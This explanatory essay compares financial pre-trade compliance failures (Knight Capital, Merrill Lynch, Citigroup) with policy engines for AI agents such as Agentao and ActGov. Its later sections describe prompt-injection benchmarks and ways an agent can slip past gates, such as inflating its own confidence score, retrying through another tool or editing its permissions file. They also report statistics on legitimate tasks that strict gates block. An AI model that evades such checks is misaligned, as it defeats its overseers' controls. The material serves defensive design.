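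The tobacco exclusion failed because the vendor's original method ignored shops that made less than 10 per cent of their revenue from tobacco, despite the promise to exclude companies regardless of revenue. In June 2020 the vendor told WisdomTree that it was adding manual checks. The new data led the model to drop 35 holdings, but the funds did not sell them until the next quarterly rebalancing on 11 September, 11 weeks after the vendor's notice. Most of these companies had been in the funds since the launch. One fund also kept holding an online retailer even though the vendor had identified it as a seller of tobacco.

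By about September 2020, WisdomTree knew from its own reports that the funds still held companies with fossil fuel activities. In November 2022, after an SEC examination, it rewrote the prospectuses to define fossil fuel activities as the three categories for which it had bought data. The new wording was far weaker, but it let investors see what the software was checking. The firm agreed to a $4 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (Chang, 2024, *WisdomTree to Pay $4m Penalty Over ESG-Marketed Funds*).

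### What tight limits cost

Even a perfectly coded limit will block some good trades. Roger Clarke, Harindra de Silva and Steven Thorley proposed a way to measure this in 2002, in a paper on portfolio constraints:

IR = TC × IC × √BR

IR, the *information ratio*, is the manager's average return above an index divided by the volatility of that extra return. IC, the *information coefficient*, is the correlation between his forecasts and the outcomes, so it measures skill. BR, or *breadth*, is the number of independent forecasts he makes in a year. TC, the *transfer coefficient*, is the correlation, after adjusting for risk, between the positions his forecasts call for and the positions he takes, and it is 1 if nothing prevents him from taking the positions they call for.

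A small example shows how the transfer coefficient is calculated. A manager forecasts that four equally risky, unrelated shares will beat the index by 3, 1, −1 and −3 per cent. With no limits, he would overweight or underweight the shares in proportion to those forecasts. Suppose his mandate bars the first share, which is not in the index, so his position in it must be zero. His overweight and underweight positions must still cancel out, so the best he can do is 0, +2, 0 and −2. The transfer coefficient here is the correlation between his forecasts and these positions, which is 8 / √(20 × 8), or 0.63.

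Suppose the charity's manager faces the same transfer coefficient, 0.63, across his whole portfolio. He has an IC of 0.05, which is modest but useful, and makes 100 independent forecasts a year. Without limits, his information ratio is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. If the volatility of his extra return is 4 per cent a year, he beats the index by 2 per cent a year on average, or $200,000 on $10 million. With the limits, he beats it by about 1.26 per cent, or $126,000. The limits cost the charity roughly $74,000 a year, and he would need about 250 independent forecasts a year, made with the same skill, to earn that back. However, a ban that removes the best of four ideas is unusually harsh. Barring one company out of 500 would normally cost very little.

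The formula measures only how much limits reduce the return from a manager's skill. If the manager has no skill, IC is zero and limits do not reduce expected return. If his forecasts are worse than guesses, limits raise it. The formula also leaves out the benefit of avoiding a rare disaster, which is often why the client wanted the limit. Schwab's looser definition would have scored well on this measure as long as the mortgage securities paid extra income and held their value.

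AI agents have no standard equivalent, but a developer can measure much the same thing by counting the legitimate tasks an agent still completes under its rules. Until someone measures how good an agent's decisions are, the expected loss from tight limits is unknown and may be zero. That seems a decent reason to start with tight limits and relax them as evidence comes in.

### Turning policy text into rules for agents

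Several research systems try to automate the translation of companies' written policies into rules that a machine can check. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentSpec, whose rules run when particular events occur, GuardAgent, which writes checking code, and ShieldAgent, which extracts logical rules from policy documents and refines them. They caution that such rules can use only facts the system can observe, and that the result is correct only if the translation keeps the intended restriction. WisdomTree and Western Asset both had similar problems.

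Few researchers have measured how often the translation fails. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) did so for two real in-house systems, a human resources (HR) assistant and a tool for a security team. A model extracts rules from the design documents and sorts them into permitted and forbidden inputs and outputs, and a second model checks its work. The software then combines the rules with some examples into a prompt, which another model uses at run time to judge whether each input or output is allowed.

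Security engineers had written their own lists of rules for comparison. The researchers also tested the finished prompts on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each system, some of which were attacks.

| Measure | HR assistant | Security tool |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' rules found by o1, the best model | 53.3% | 19.4% |
| Engineers' rules found by GPT-OSS 120B | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Inputs judged correctly by GPT-4o | 73% | 70% |
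| Outputs judged correctly by GPT-4o | 71% | 68% |

So the best model missed nearly half the rules for one system and four-fifths for the other. It did worst on forbidden inputs, scoring zero for both systems on a measure that counts both missed rules and false ones. Missing a prohibition is usually worse than missing a permission, because somebody complains when the agent refuses legitimate work, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the agent does the forbidden thing.

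Errors at the judging stage also add up over a task. If a model judges 73 per cent of steps correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will judge every step of a ten-step task correctly only about 4 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy, it would do so about 90 per cent of the time.

Kholkar and Ahuja regard accuracy of around 70 per cent as useful for a first line of defence that passes unclear cases to a person. That is fair as long as a stronger check backs it up. They also report that engineers asked for changes to both sets of rules but deployed them after only minimal changes. This is hard to reconcile with so many missing rules, unless the missing rules mattered little or the engineers overlooked them too. Reviewers are generally better at spotting a wrong rule than a missing one.

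The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and most are several generations old. Current models very likely find more of the rules, though these experiments can't show how many more. The three enforcement cases also don't give an error rate for human coders, so it isn't clear how far behind them the models were.

A firm can test the coded rule before relying on it, whoever wrote it. For the charity's 5 per cent cap, the rule should pass an order for $50,000, refuse one for $50,001, and count a subsidiary's bonds towards the parent's total. A model could draft both the rule and the tests, but the charity or its manager should supply the expected answers, because any mistake in the model's interpretation of the cap is likely to appear in both. Tests are more reliable for code than for a prompt, because code that passes a test will give the same answer when it is run again.

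### Signed mandates for agents' payments

Payment companies are trying to avoid much of this translation by having the user approve a short, machine-readable mandate. One example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025 and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. Nawrocki (2026) reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that a new version lets agents pay while the user is absent. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is now developing standards from AP2 and Mastercard's related contribution, Verifiable Intent, so details may change.

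AP2 uses two mandates. A *Checkout Mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and a *Payment Mandate* covers how it may pay. Each can be *open*, meaning that it sets conditions for a future purchase, or *closed*, meaning that it authorises one specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

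1. The shopping agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. Both include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the user the terms. She confirms her identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs.
3. The price falls to $95. The shop signs a record of the final order, and the agent signs closed mandates tied to that record by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order.
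4. The shop checks the order against the user's conditions. The company that supplies her payment details separately checks the payment. Both must use deterministic code.
5. If everything matches, the payment goes ahead and the parties receive signed receipts. If not, the agent gets an error.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists conditions like those in an investment mandate: an amount range, permitted payees, permitted cards or accounts, a date range, a limit on how often the agent can reuse the mandate, and a total budget. The company that checks the payment has to keep a running total of spending against the budget.

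Even mandates this short can lead to coding errors. The specification defines the amount range in whole cents, yet its example sets a maximum of 100.50. A programmer who copied the example might conclude that the field is in dollars. If another developer then set a maximum of 10,000, meaning $100, the programmer's software would allow spending of up to $10,000. The specification doesn't state whether the budget is in dollars or cents. Its example is 1000.00, and software that compared this figure directly with payments in cents would reject a $95 pair of shoes for exceeding a $1,000 budget. These mistakes are simple to fix, but companies could easily make them because many have to implement the protocol separately.

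Lists of payees can recreate Schwab's problem. Dakota, a payments company with its own spending mandates for agents, can give each payee a separate budget. If an agent may pay three suppliers $1,000 a month each, adding a fourth raises its possible spending from $3,000 to $4,000, although nobody has changed an approved amount. Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the rule also caps total spending or the number of payments. Customers can always remove a payee, because that can only reduce what the agent may spend.

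Under AP2, someone still has to interpret what the user wants. Another of its examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The price limit fits a standard field, but somebody has to decide which seats count as "close" and rely on the seller's labels for them. Developers can define new kinds of condition if they specify how to evaluate them, and a merchant that is unsure can require the user to come back and confirm. But the shopping agent drafts the mandate, so if it has misunderstood the user, the only safeguard is that she notices before she signs. Her signature then proves that she approved the mandate, even if it doesn't match what she meant.

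These mandates also help only if the companies handling a payment can see and check them. Ordinary card payments don't routinely carry information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, was developing a way to share this information. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

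A mandate can also outlast the user's reasons for giving it. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour. But a mandate to buy a pair of shoes when they get cheaper might have to last months. In that time the user might lose her job or buy the shoes herself, and if she forgot to cancel the mandate, it could still pass every check when the price fell.

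## Checks before an action is carried out

A mandate can prevent a prohibited trade only if someone checks the trade against it. A pre-trade compliance system does this before the order leaves the firm. If the firm checks the next morning instead, the client already owns whatever the manager bought.

### From order to decision

Take the charity with the $10 million portfolio, whose manager wants to add $80,000 of a company's shares to a $450,000 holding. That would break its 5 per cent cap on any one issuer. A typical system would handle the order like this:

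1. The system intercepts the order. The manager's trading screen sends every order there first and has no other route to a broker.
2. It calculates the portfolio as it would stand after the trade, with a larger holding and less cash.
3. It tests every rule in the mandate against that future portfolio. The company sells no tobacco and its shares are listed, so the order passes those rules, but it fails the issuer cap.
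4. It releases the order if every rule passes. If a rule fails, it applies the response that the firm chose for that rule in advance. A *hard block* stops the order outright, while a *soft block* holds it until someone overrides the warning.
5. It logs the order, the data it used, the result of each test and the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

The second step is necessary because most of the limits apply to the portfolio, and an order alone doesn't contain enough information to test them. The same $80,000 purchase would be fine if the charity had only $300,000 invested in the company. If the mandate also required at least 20 per cent in government bonds, a sale of those bonds could fail too, because it could take the charity below the minimum.

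The charity's manager might hard-block tobacco companies, since that ban has no exceptions. The rule that he may use derivatives "only to reduce risk" is better suited to a soft block, because someone has to ask him why he is making the trade.

### Old prices and simultaneous orders

The calculation also needs current data. Suppose the company's securities rose by 8 per cent this morning, the system still uses last night's prices, and the manager orders $50,000 of the shares. At the old prices, the purchase would bring the holding to exactly the 5 per cent limit, so the order passes. At current prices, the existing holding is worth $486,000 in a portfolio of $10,036,000, and the purchase takes it to 5.3 per cent. The firm has caused an active breach, but its log records that the order passed the check.

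The firm could pay for live prices or set a lower cap to leave a margin. A cap of 4.6 per cent on overnight prices would allow for an 8 per cent price rise, but on ordinary days the charity would give up $40,000 of its permitted holding.

Simultaneous orders can break the cap, just as they could break the retired client's purchase budget. If two colleagues each order $40,000 of the shares for the charity in the same second, each order passes on its own, but together they take the holding to 5.3 per cent. Counting waiting orders prevents this only if the system checks and reserves the room left under the cap in one indivisible step. Zhou and Zhang recommend the same for AI agents that share a limit, such as two agents both trying to buy the one item their user wants.

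A cautious system counts a purchase against the limit as soon as it releases the order, but counts a sale only after it executes, because a sell order that is never filled frees no room. However, an order to buy well below the market price can sit unfilled all day and block other orders.

Retries are harder to check when an AI agent makes them. Suppose the retired client's agent orders $40,000 of the bond fund and the connection fails before the broker replies, so the agent doesn't know whether the purchase went through. An ordinary program would resend the request with the same identifier so that the broker could recognise the duplicate. An agent might instead send two orders for $20,000 or use a different tool, and Zhou and Zhang point out that the identifier then no longer matches. They suggest keeping a record of the first request and treating its amount as possibly spent until the service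 confirms what happened. The policy engine should keep that record, because the agent has lost track of the purchase.

### SEC Rule 15c3-5

Clients and firms choose most of their pre-trade checks, but the law requires American brokers to run some of them. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, after the "flash crash" of 6 May that year, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1,000 points in a few minutes (Fortune, 2016). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers trade there under the broker's identifier.

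The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders whose price or size is unreasonable, either individually or over a short period. Other controls must stop customers from buying or selling securities they may not trade and keep unauthorised people off the trading system. Surveillance staff must immediately receive a report of each executed trade.

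If the thresholds are set in advance, nobody has to decide during busy trading how much exposure is too much, and the system can apply the thresholds as fast as orders arrive.

The rule also specifies who runs the checks. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), which introduced the rule, puts them under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer that trades through the broker has a reason to loosen any check that slows or refuses its orders, so the broker can't simply rely on the customer's software. The broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better, but only by written contract and after investigating that customer thoroughly. The broker stays responsible for the result, and it can't hand over the credit, price and size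 checks at all.

Both ideas apply to AI agents. A policy engine must have its limits set before the agent starts, and it must run where the agent can't change its rules, settings or data. For example, a permissions file can't effectively limit a coding agent that can edit it.

Rule 15c3-5 does less for the client, because it is meant to protect the broker, other traders and the market. If the retired client's agent tries to put her whole $40,000 into shares of one small drug company, the order will probably pass every check the rule requires, because she has the money and the order is too small to disturb the market.

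### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made unintended trades for 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to SMARS, an automatic router that split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. The router's servers still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and never retested the old code.

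In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight didn't have anyone else check the work. When orders with the switch on reached that server on 1 August, Power Peg started and sent child orders without counting them. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

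Knight's checks against mistaken orders were in the systems that handled orders before the router, and the 212 orders they examined were correct. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders going in. The safest place for a check is therefore the last point before an action takes effect. A policy engine could have the same weakness as Knight's systems if it approved an agent's plan but not the calls that followed, or if it checked a call to a tool but not the hundreds of requests the tool then sent.

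Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades collected, but no software enforced it. If the positions built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. The firm's main monitoring program, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had executed. It raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the people watching it had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

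Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. While the orders kept going out, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg then started on those too. Before the opening, Knight had also received 97 automatic emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

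In its earlier reviews, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router failed. The firm paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Limits too high to stop anything

Unlike Knight, Merrill Lynch had software that refused orders above fixed limits. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, the firm used hard blocks to check each order's number of shares, value and price, and to catch duplicates. But senior managers of the business units set many of the thresholds, and they set them very high. For most orders from one unit, the maximum was between 5 million and 25 million shares.

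The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a stock for which Merrill limited orders to 5 million shares, more than 60 times the roughly 79,000 that traded each day. The SEC found that mistaken orders from Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In May 2013, a Merrill trader who worried that an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum might not go through entered another for 150,000 without cancelling the first. The price fell from more than $90 to one cent in less than a second. Fortune reports that Merrill's control would have allowed an order for 10 million shares.

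Merrill reviewed these controls periodically and concluded that they were working as expected. They would have blocked an order for 30 million shares, but Merrill never considered in these reviews whether the thresholds were low enough to catch a realistic mistake. It paid $12.5 million, the largest penalty under the rule at that time, without admitting or denying the findings. After the investigation began, it cut some of its 25-million-share limits to 50,000.

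A firm can test a threshold by applying it to past orders, including known mistakes. Besides the Anadarko order, Merrill had mistakenly sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco all at once instead of over the day, and had sold 381,020 shares of Qualys with the wrong algorithm. A 5-million-share limit would have stopped none of these orders. A 100,000-share limit would have stopped all three, but also many sensible orders in heavily traded companies, so a limit tied to each stock's normal trading volume works better.

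That kind of limit must also be set at a sensible level. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes a 2026 settlement over faults that lasted from November 2021 to April 2026, mostly at Cowen, a broker that merged into TD Securities. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* gives the figures without naming the firm. The firm capped each order at 500 per cent of the share's average daily volume. For a company with a million shares traded on an average day, that allows a single order for 5 million. The firm later cut the cap to 30 per cent, which would allow 300,000.

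Cowen also compared the price of each new order with the market price, but it did not repeat this check when clients amended their orders electronically. A client could enter an order at $100, pass the check, and then change the price to $150. Policy engines for AI agents have to check edits too, because a tool that edits an existing order or payment can do as much damage as one that creates it.

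The firm was fined $85,000, part of a $225,000 total that included a related matter. FindKnowDo reports that the predecessor firm settled with four self-regulators in September 2023 over the same volume control, and said then that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but FX News Group reports no relevant disciplinary history. If FindKnowDo is right, the firm left the limit too high after promising regulators to deal with it, although lowering it should mostly have meant changing one number.

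An AI agent's limits can be just as ineffective. If an account holds $40,000, a maximum order of $40,000 will never block anything the account can pay for. If the retired client expects her agent to buy bond funds in amounts of about $5,000, a limit of $6,000 would catch an order with an extra zero.

### A ban that nobody enforced

Stirlingshire Investments, a small New York broker, banned customers from buying inverse and leveraged exchange-traded funds in its written procedures, but had no means of applying the ban. A leveraged fund typically aims for a multiple of an index's daily return, and an inverse fund aims for the opposite of that return. Both can disappoint people who hold them for long. If an index falls by 10 per cent and regains its old level the next day, a fund that doubles each day's return loses 20 per cent, then gains 22.2 per cent, and ends up 2.2 per cent down.

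FINRA found that three Stirlingshire brokers had nonetheless recommended such funds to more than 25 retail customers. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Dings a BD for Lacking Leveraged ETF Policies* (2026) dates the failures from November 2022 to April 2024. The procedures required supervisors to cancel any purchase of these funds, but the firm gave them no alerts, exception reports or other tools for finding such purchases. In January 2026, the firm accepted a $40,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings.

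This rule would have been easy to automate. Every order identifies the security being traded, so the firm needed only a list of the banned funds, someone to keep it current, and a hard block on buying any fund on the list.

Stirlingshire's ban was a *stated rule*, which a firm gives to people and relies on them to follow. Merrill's share limits were *enforced rules*, because software outside the trader's control applied them to his orders whether or not he knew about them. The sentence "Never spend more than $40,000" is a stated rule in an AI agent's instructions, but an enforced rule in a policy engine that the agent can't alter. A rule is enforced if the action it forbids is blocked even when the actor ignores the rule.

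A gate can also enforce the wrong thing. Let G(*a*, *c*, *t*) be the set of actions that a gate would let actor *a* take for client *c* at time *t*. The gate keeps the actor within his action scope if

G(*a*, *c*, *t*) ⊆ S(*a*, *c*, *t*)

which means that everything the gate lets through is also something he may do. Merrill's gate failed this test because it let through far more than any trader should have sent. A gate that refuses every order passes the test, so a fair evaluation also has to measure how much permitted work gets through.

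Zhou and Zhang use a similar condition and give an example of how a system can break it even when each component works correctly by its own standards. A user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail service finds the credential genuine and would also deliver the summary to Bob. The system had recorded the restriction to Alice in an enforceable form but never passed it to the mail service, which could have applied it.

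Telling agents the rules is still useful, regardless of how reliably they obey them. An agent told its limit can plan a purchase within it, instead of discovering the limit through repeated refusals.

### Agentao

Policy engines are the AI counterpart of pre-trade compliance systems. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe one with public code, which stands between an agent and its tools. For each proposed call it decides to allow the call, deny it, or prompt someone for confirmation. Denying works like a hard block and prompting like a soft block. The engine goes through its rules in a fixed order:

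1. It denies anything that a built-in safety check marks as unsafe.
2. If the agent is in read-only mode, it denies any tool that could change something.
3. It denies anything that matches a prohibition set for this particular run.
4. It applies the first matching rule from the user or the host, which is the application that runs the agent.
5. It applies the first matching rule for the agent's current mode. One mode, for instance, allows edits within a project but prompts for broader commands.
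6. If no rule matches, it prompts when the tool carries a mark that requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

The order in which rules are checked can change what the agent may do. Suppose the retired client's application has a standing rule that allows purchases of bond funds, but today she wants only a report and prohibits all trading for this run. The agent can't buy because her prohibition is checked first. If the standing rule were checked first, the agent could buy bond funds despite the prohibition.

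In the last step, Agentao allows any recognised tool that has no applicable rule and isn't marked as needing confirmation, though it blocks tools it doesn't recognise. If a developer forgot to mark the order tool and no rule covered it, the agent could place orders without confirmation. For tools that move money, it would be safer to ask for confirmation or block the call when no rule matches.

In one example in *Agentao*, an agent drafts replies to customers' complaints, and the engine lets it send a reply only if a confidence score is at least 0.9. The engine enforces this threshold every time, but the model supplies the score as an argument of the call, so a model that is overconfident or misled by a malicious message can pass by writing 0.95. A trader who graded the risk of his own orders could get around a risk limit in the same way. A score from a separate check would be a better basis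 for the decision.

Jin and colleagues also consider an agent that runs on a schedule with nobody there to answer a prompt. The host has to decide in advance what the agent may do, and the run should fail visibly if the agent needs further permission. When Agentao refuses a call, it tells the model about the refusal and instructs it not to try another way. The model could ignore that instruction, but the engine would also check the next attempt.

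Jin and colleagues illustrate the design with three example uses but report no measurements, so it isn't known how many violations Agentao would stop or how much useful work it would block. Dakota's spending mandates are a narrower, commercial version of the same idea. They limit whom an agent can pay and how much.

### ActGov and its rivals

*ActGov* reports measurements. Its policies include *task permissions*, which are derived from the user's request, and *hard invariants*, which hold for every task, such as a ban on sending data out in response to instructions in untrusted text. They also include *procedural obligations*, which set conditions for doubtful cases, such as the approval that the retired client had to give before her agent could make a transfer.

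Before anyone deploys the policies, a program called Z3 searches for a case in which they would break a safety requirement. In symbols, it looks for a set of facts *r* and a decision *v* such that

P(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬A(*r*, *v*)

where P means that the policies produce that decision and ¬A means that the decision violates the requirement. The facts can take only a limited number of values, so the search can cover every combination. If it finds a violation, a model revises the policies and the search starts again.

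This proof covers the policies but not the facts the policies use. A model supplies some of those facts, such as where an account number came from. If the model gets one wrong, the engine will apply a sound rule to incorrect information, much as Western Asset's system did after someone changed a security's type.

The ActGov team tested the system on AgentDojo, which has 629 security cases in areas such as banking and travel, and on AgentDyn, which has 560 with longer and less predictable tasks. In each case an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. The team built the policies on half of the cases, with GPT-5.5 as the drafter and people reviewing the result, then froze them and tested on the other half. It compared ActGov with several rivals, including DRIFT, Progent, which tests each call's tool and arguments against rules, and CaMeL, which separates planning from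 the processing of untrusted data. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks finished without an attack | Tasks finished under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo | DRIFT | 79.6% | 75.3% | 6.3% |
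| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 20.4% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | DRIFT | 30.0% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDyn, ActGov cut successful attacks from about 24 to 2 in 280 cases. It also stopped the agent from finishing ten of the 46 ordinary tasks it could otherwise finish. This loss varied with the model, and there was none with Qwen3.6-flash as the agent.

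Whether the protection is worth the lost work depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose one run in 100 is attacked in the ways AgentDyn tests. Over 10,000 runs with DeepSeek, ActGov would prevent about 8 successful attacks and leave about 1,675 more tasks unfinished. It would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than about 210 times the harm of an unfinished task. Emptying the retired client's account would easily do that much harm, but adding a false entry to her calendar probably wouldn't. This supports strict gates on the few tools that can do serious damage and looser ones elsewhere.

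ActGov also had an advantage over the other systems because its policies came from the same benchmark used to test it. With policies built from AgentDojo, the agent finished only 10 per cent of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, fewer than with Progent. With policies built from AgentDyn, it finished 22.4 per cent on AgentDojo, compared with 81.6 per cent with Progent. No attack succeeded in either test, but only because the engine blocked nearly everything unfamiliar. A brokerage using such an engine would have to build its policies from brokerage tasks and rebuild them when it added new tools.

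Human review also seems to have helped, though the comparison is imperfect because the policies that models drafted without it went through fewer rounds and used less data. With those AgentDyn policies, the agent finished between 28 and 53 per cent of ordinary tasks, depending on which model had drafted them. At most 0.7 per cent of attacks succeeded with any of these policies, so the security results alone would not have revealed the difference in tasks finished.

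### Free text, clicks and code

All of these engines work best on calls with clear names and arguments. Agents also write messages, click on screens and run programs, and these actions give a gate much less information.

Free text is hard to check because the dangerous part has no field of its own. If the retired client's agent emails her accountant, a rule can check the address, but her account password could be anywhere in the message. One answer is to track where the data came from instead of trying to understand the text. Zhou and Zhang describe Fides, which labels information as confidential or untrusted and keeps those labels attached as the agent works, so a check can block confidential material however the agent words it. Such tracking can prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. CaMeL, which also follows data through the agent's work, finished a fifth of the ordinary tasks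 on AgentDojo and none on AgentDyn, although ActGov's team had adapted it for the test and may not have shown it at its best.

Even a one-word answer can be unsafe to accept. Zhou and Zhang imagine a system that lets an outside source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a confidential draft has approval for release. A filter on the format would accept a "yes" from anyone, so the gate must check that the source is entitled to give that answer.

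A click is harder to check, because the call may contain only a position on the screen. The same coordinates could fall on "Cancel" today and on "Confirm purchase" after the website changes its layout. VeriSafe Agent, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, compares the change a click should cause with a written specification of what the user wants. This requires a good model of the application, which someone has to keep up to date. For websites, it is often simpler to check the browser's requests, as ceLLMate does.

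The effects of running a program are the hardest to see in advance. In one of the *Agentao* examples, an agent analyses a company's sales data by writing a script and then running it. A gate might allow both steps, since writing a file in the project folder and running an analysis are ordinary parts of the job. But the command to run the script contains only the script's name, and the script could send the whole sales table to a stranger. The firm can run the script in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no network connection and access only to the files the script needs. AgentBound applies similar restrictions to the programs that provide an agent's tools.

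The sandbox can catch every attempt to open a connection, including ones that a check on tool calls would miss. But it has access only to a network address and some data, so it can't distinguish a routine backup from a leak. The firm may therefore need both the policy engine, to judge what an action means, and the sandbox, to block connections that bypass the engine.

A pre-trade system can't test a client's voicemail that says "get me out of that fund if it drops much further". The broker first has to turn it into an order with a security, a quantity and a price, which the system can check. Many of an AI agent's clicks and scripts also end in a structured request to a bank, a shop or a database, and software can check that request before it goes through. The body of an email remains free text, so if a mistake there would be serious, the user has to read each message before the agent sends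 it or do without the email tool.

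## Warnings, overrides and human approval

In many checks, a person makes the final decision. The retired client reads an email before her agent sends it, and a supervisor at a brokerage decides whether to release an order that software has stopped. People can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but only if they look closely, and there is now good evidence that they often don't.

### Why firms allow overrides

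No rule fits every case. Suppose the data vendor used by the charity's manager still lists a food company as a tobacco seller, although the company sold its cigarette business last year. The system blocks an order that the charity would be happy with. Here the firm should correct the record, which also prevents the same error on later orders.

Sometimes an exception is right even when the rule works as written. A firm might warn about any order larger than 30 per cent of a share's normal daily trading volume, because a big sale can push the price down. A client who needs the cash by Friday to buy a house may sensibly accept a lower price. If the firm blocked such orders outright, her broker might split the sale into four smaller ones, and the firm would have no record of the exception.

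A firm can waive only the limits it set itself. The charity set the 5 per cent cap on any one issuer, so only the charity can allow 6 per cent, even if the manager's screen has a button that releases the order.

### A sound override

Suppose the charity's manager wants to sell $500,000 of share index futures, and a soft block holds the order because the mandate allows derivatives only to reduce risk. He shouldn't be able to release the order himself, because he wants the trade. It should go to a compliance officer whom the firm has authorised to decide such cases. She asks for his reason, and he answers that the charity must pay for a building in March and wants protection against a fall in share prices until then. She can confirm this with the charity. The system records her name, the warning and the reason, and releases only that order, so a similar order next week would need a new decision.

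Someone other than the person who made them should later review a sample of overrides. If people override a rule nine times out of ten, the rule probably needs rewriting. If one manager accounts for most of the overrides, or the recorded reason is always "OK", the problem is more likely to be the people making the overrides.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders for $444 billion. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of the largest ones. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar amount. Each unit was worth about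 $7,684.

The trader did check the order's total value on the screen. But a data feed was down, so the system had multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price. The screen showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode the soft warnings without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which stopped $248 billion of orders (58 of the 349). The most useful soft warning was about the total size of the basket, which had passed a $100 million threshold that the intended sale would not have reached. It was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, gave no amount.

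The long list only partly explains the mistake, because the trader also clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that showed the total value of the remaining orders. That total was about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Someone who has just dismissed hundreds of warnings may treat the next one as routine.

Further controls blocked or suspended most of the remaining orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after submitting the orders. During the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The colleagues covering for the usual monitoring desk that morning received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both for wider failings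 in its controls as well as the error itself.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion. London had none, and the FCA found that such a block would have stopped every order. Citigroup added one there 11 days later. But if the trader's mistake had been just an extra zero, the resulting $580 million basket would have passed that block, and stopping it would have depended largely on the trader heeding a warning. Hard blocks can stop absurdly large orders, but a firm still needs working warnings for unusual orders below the limit.

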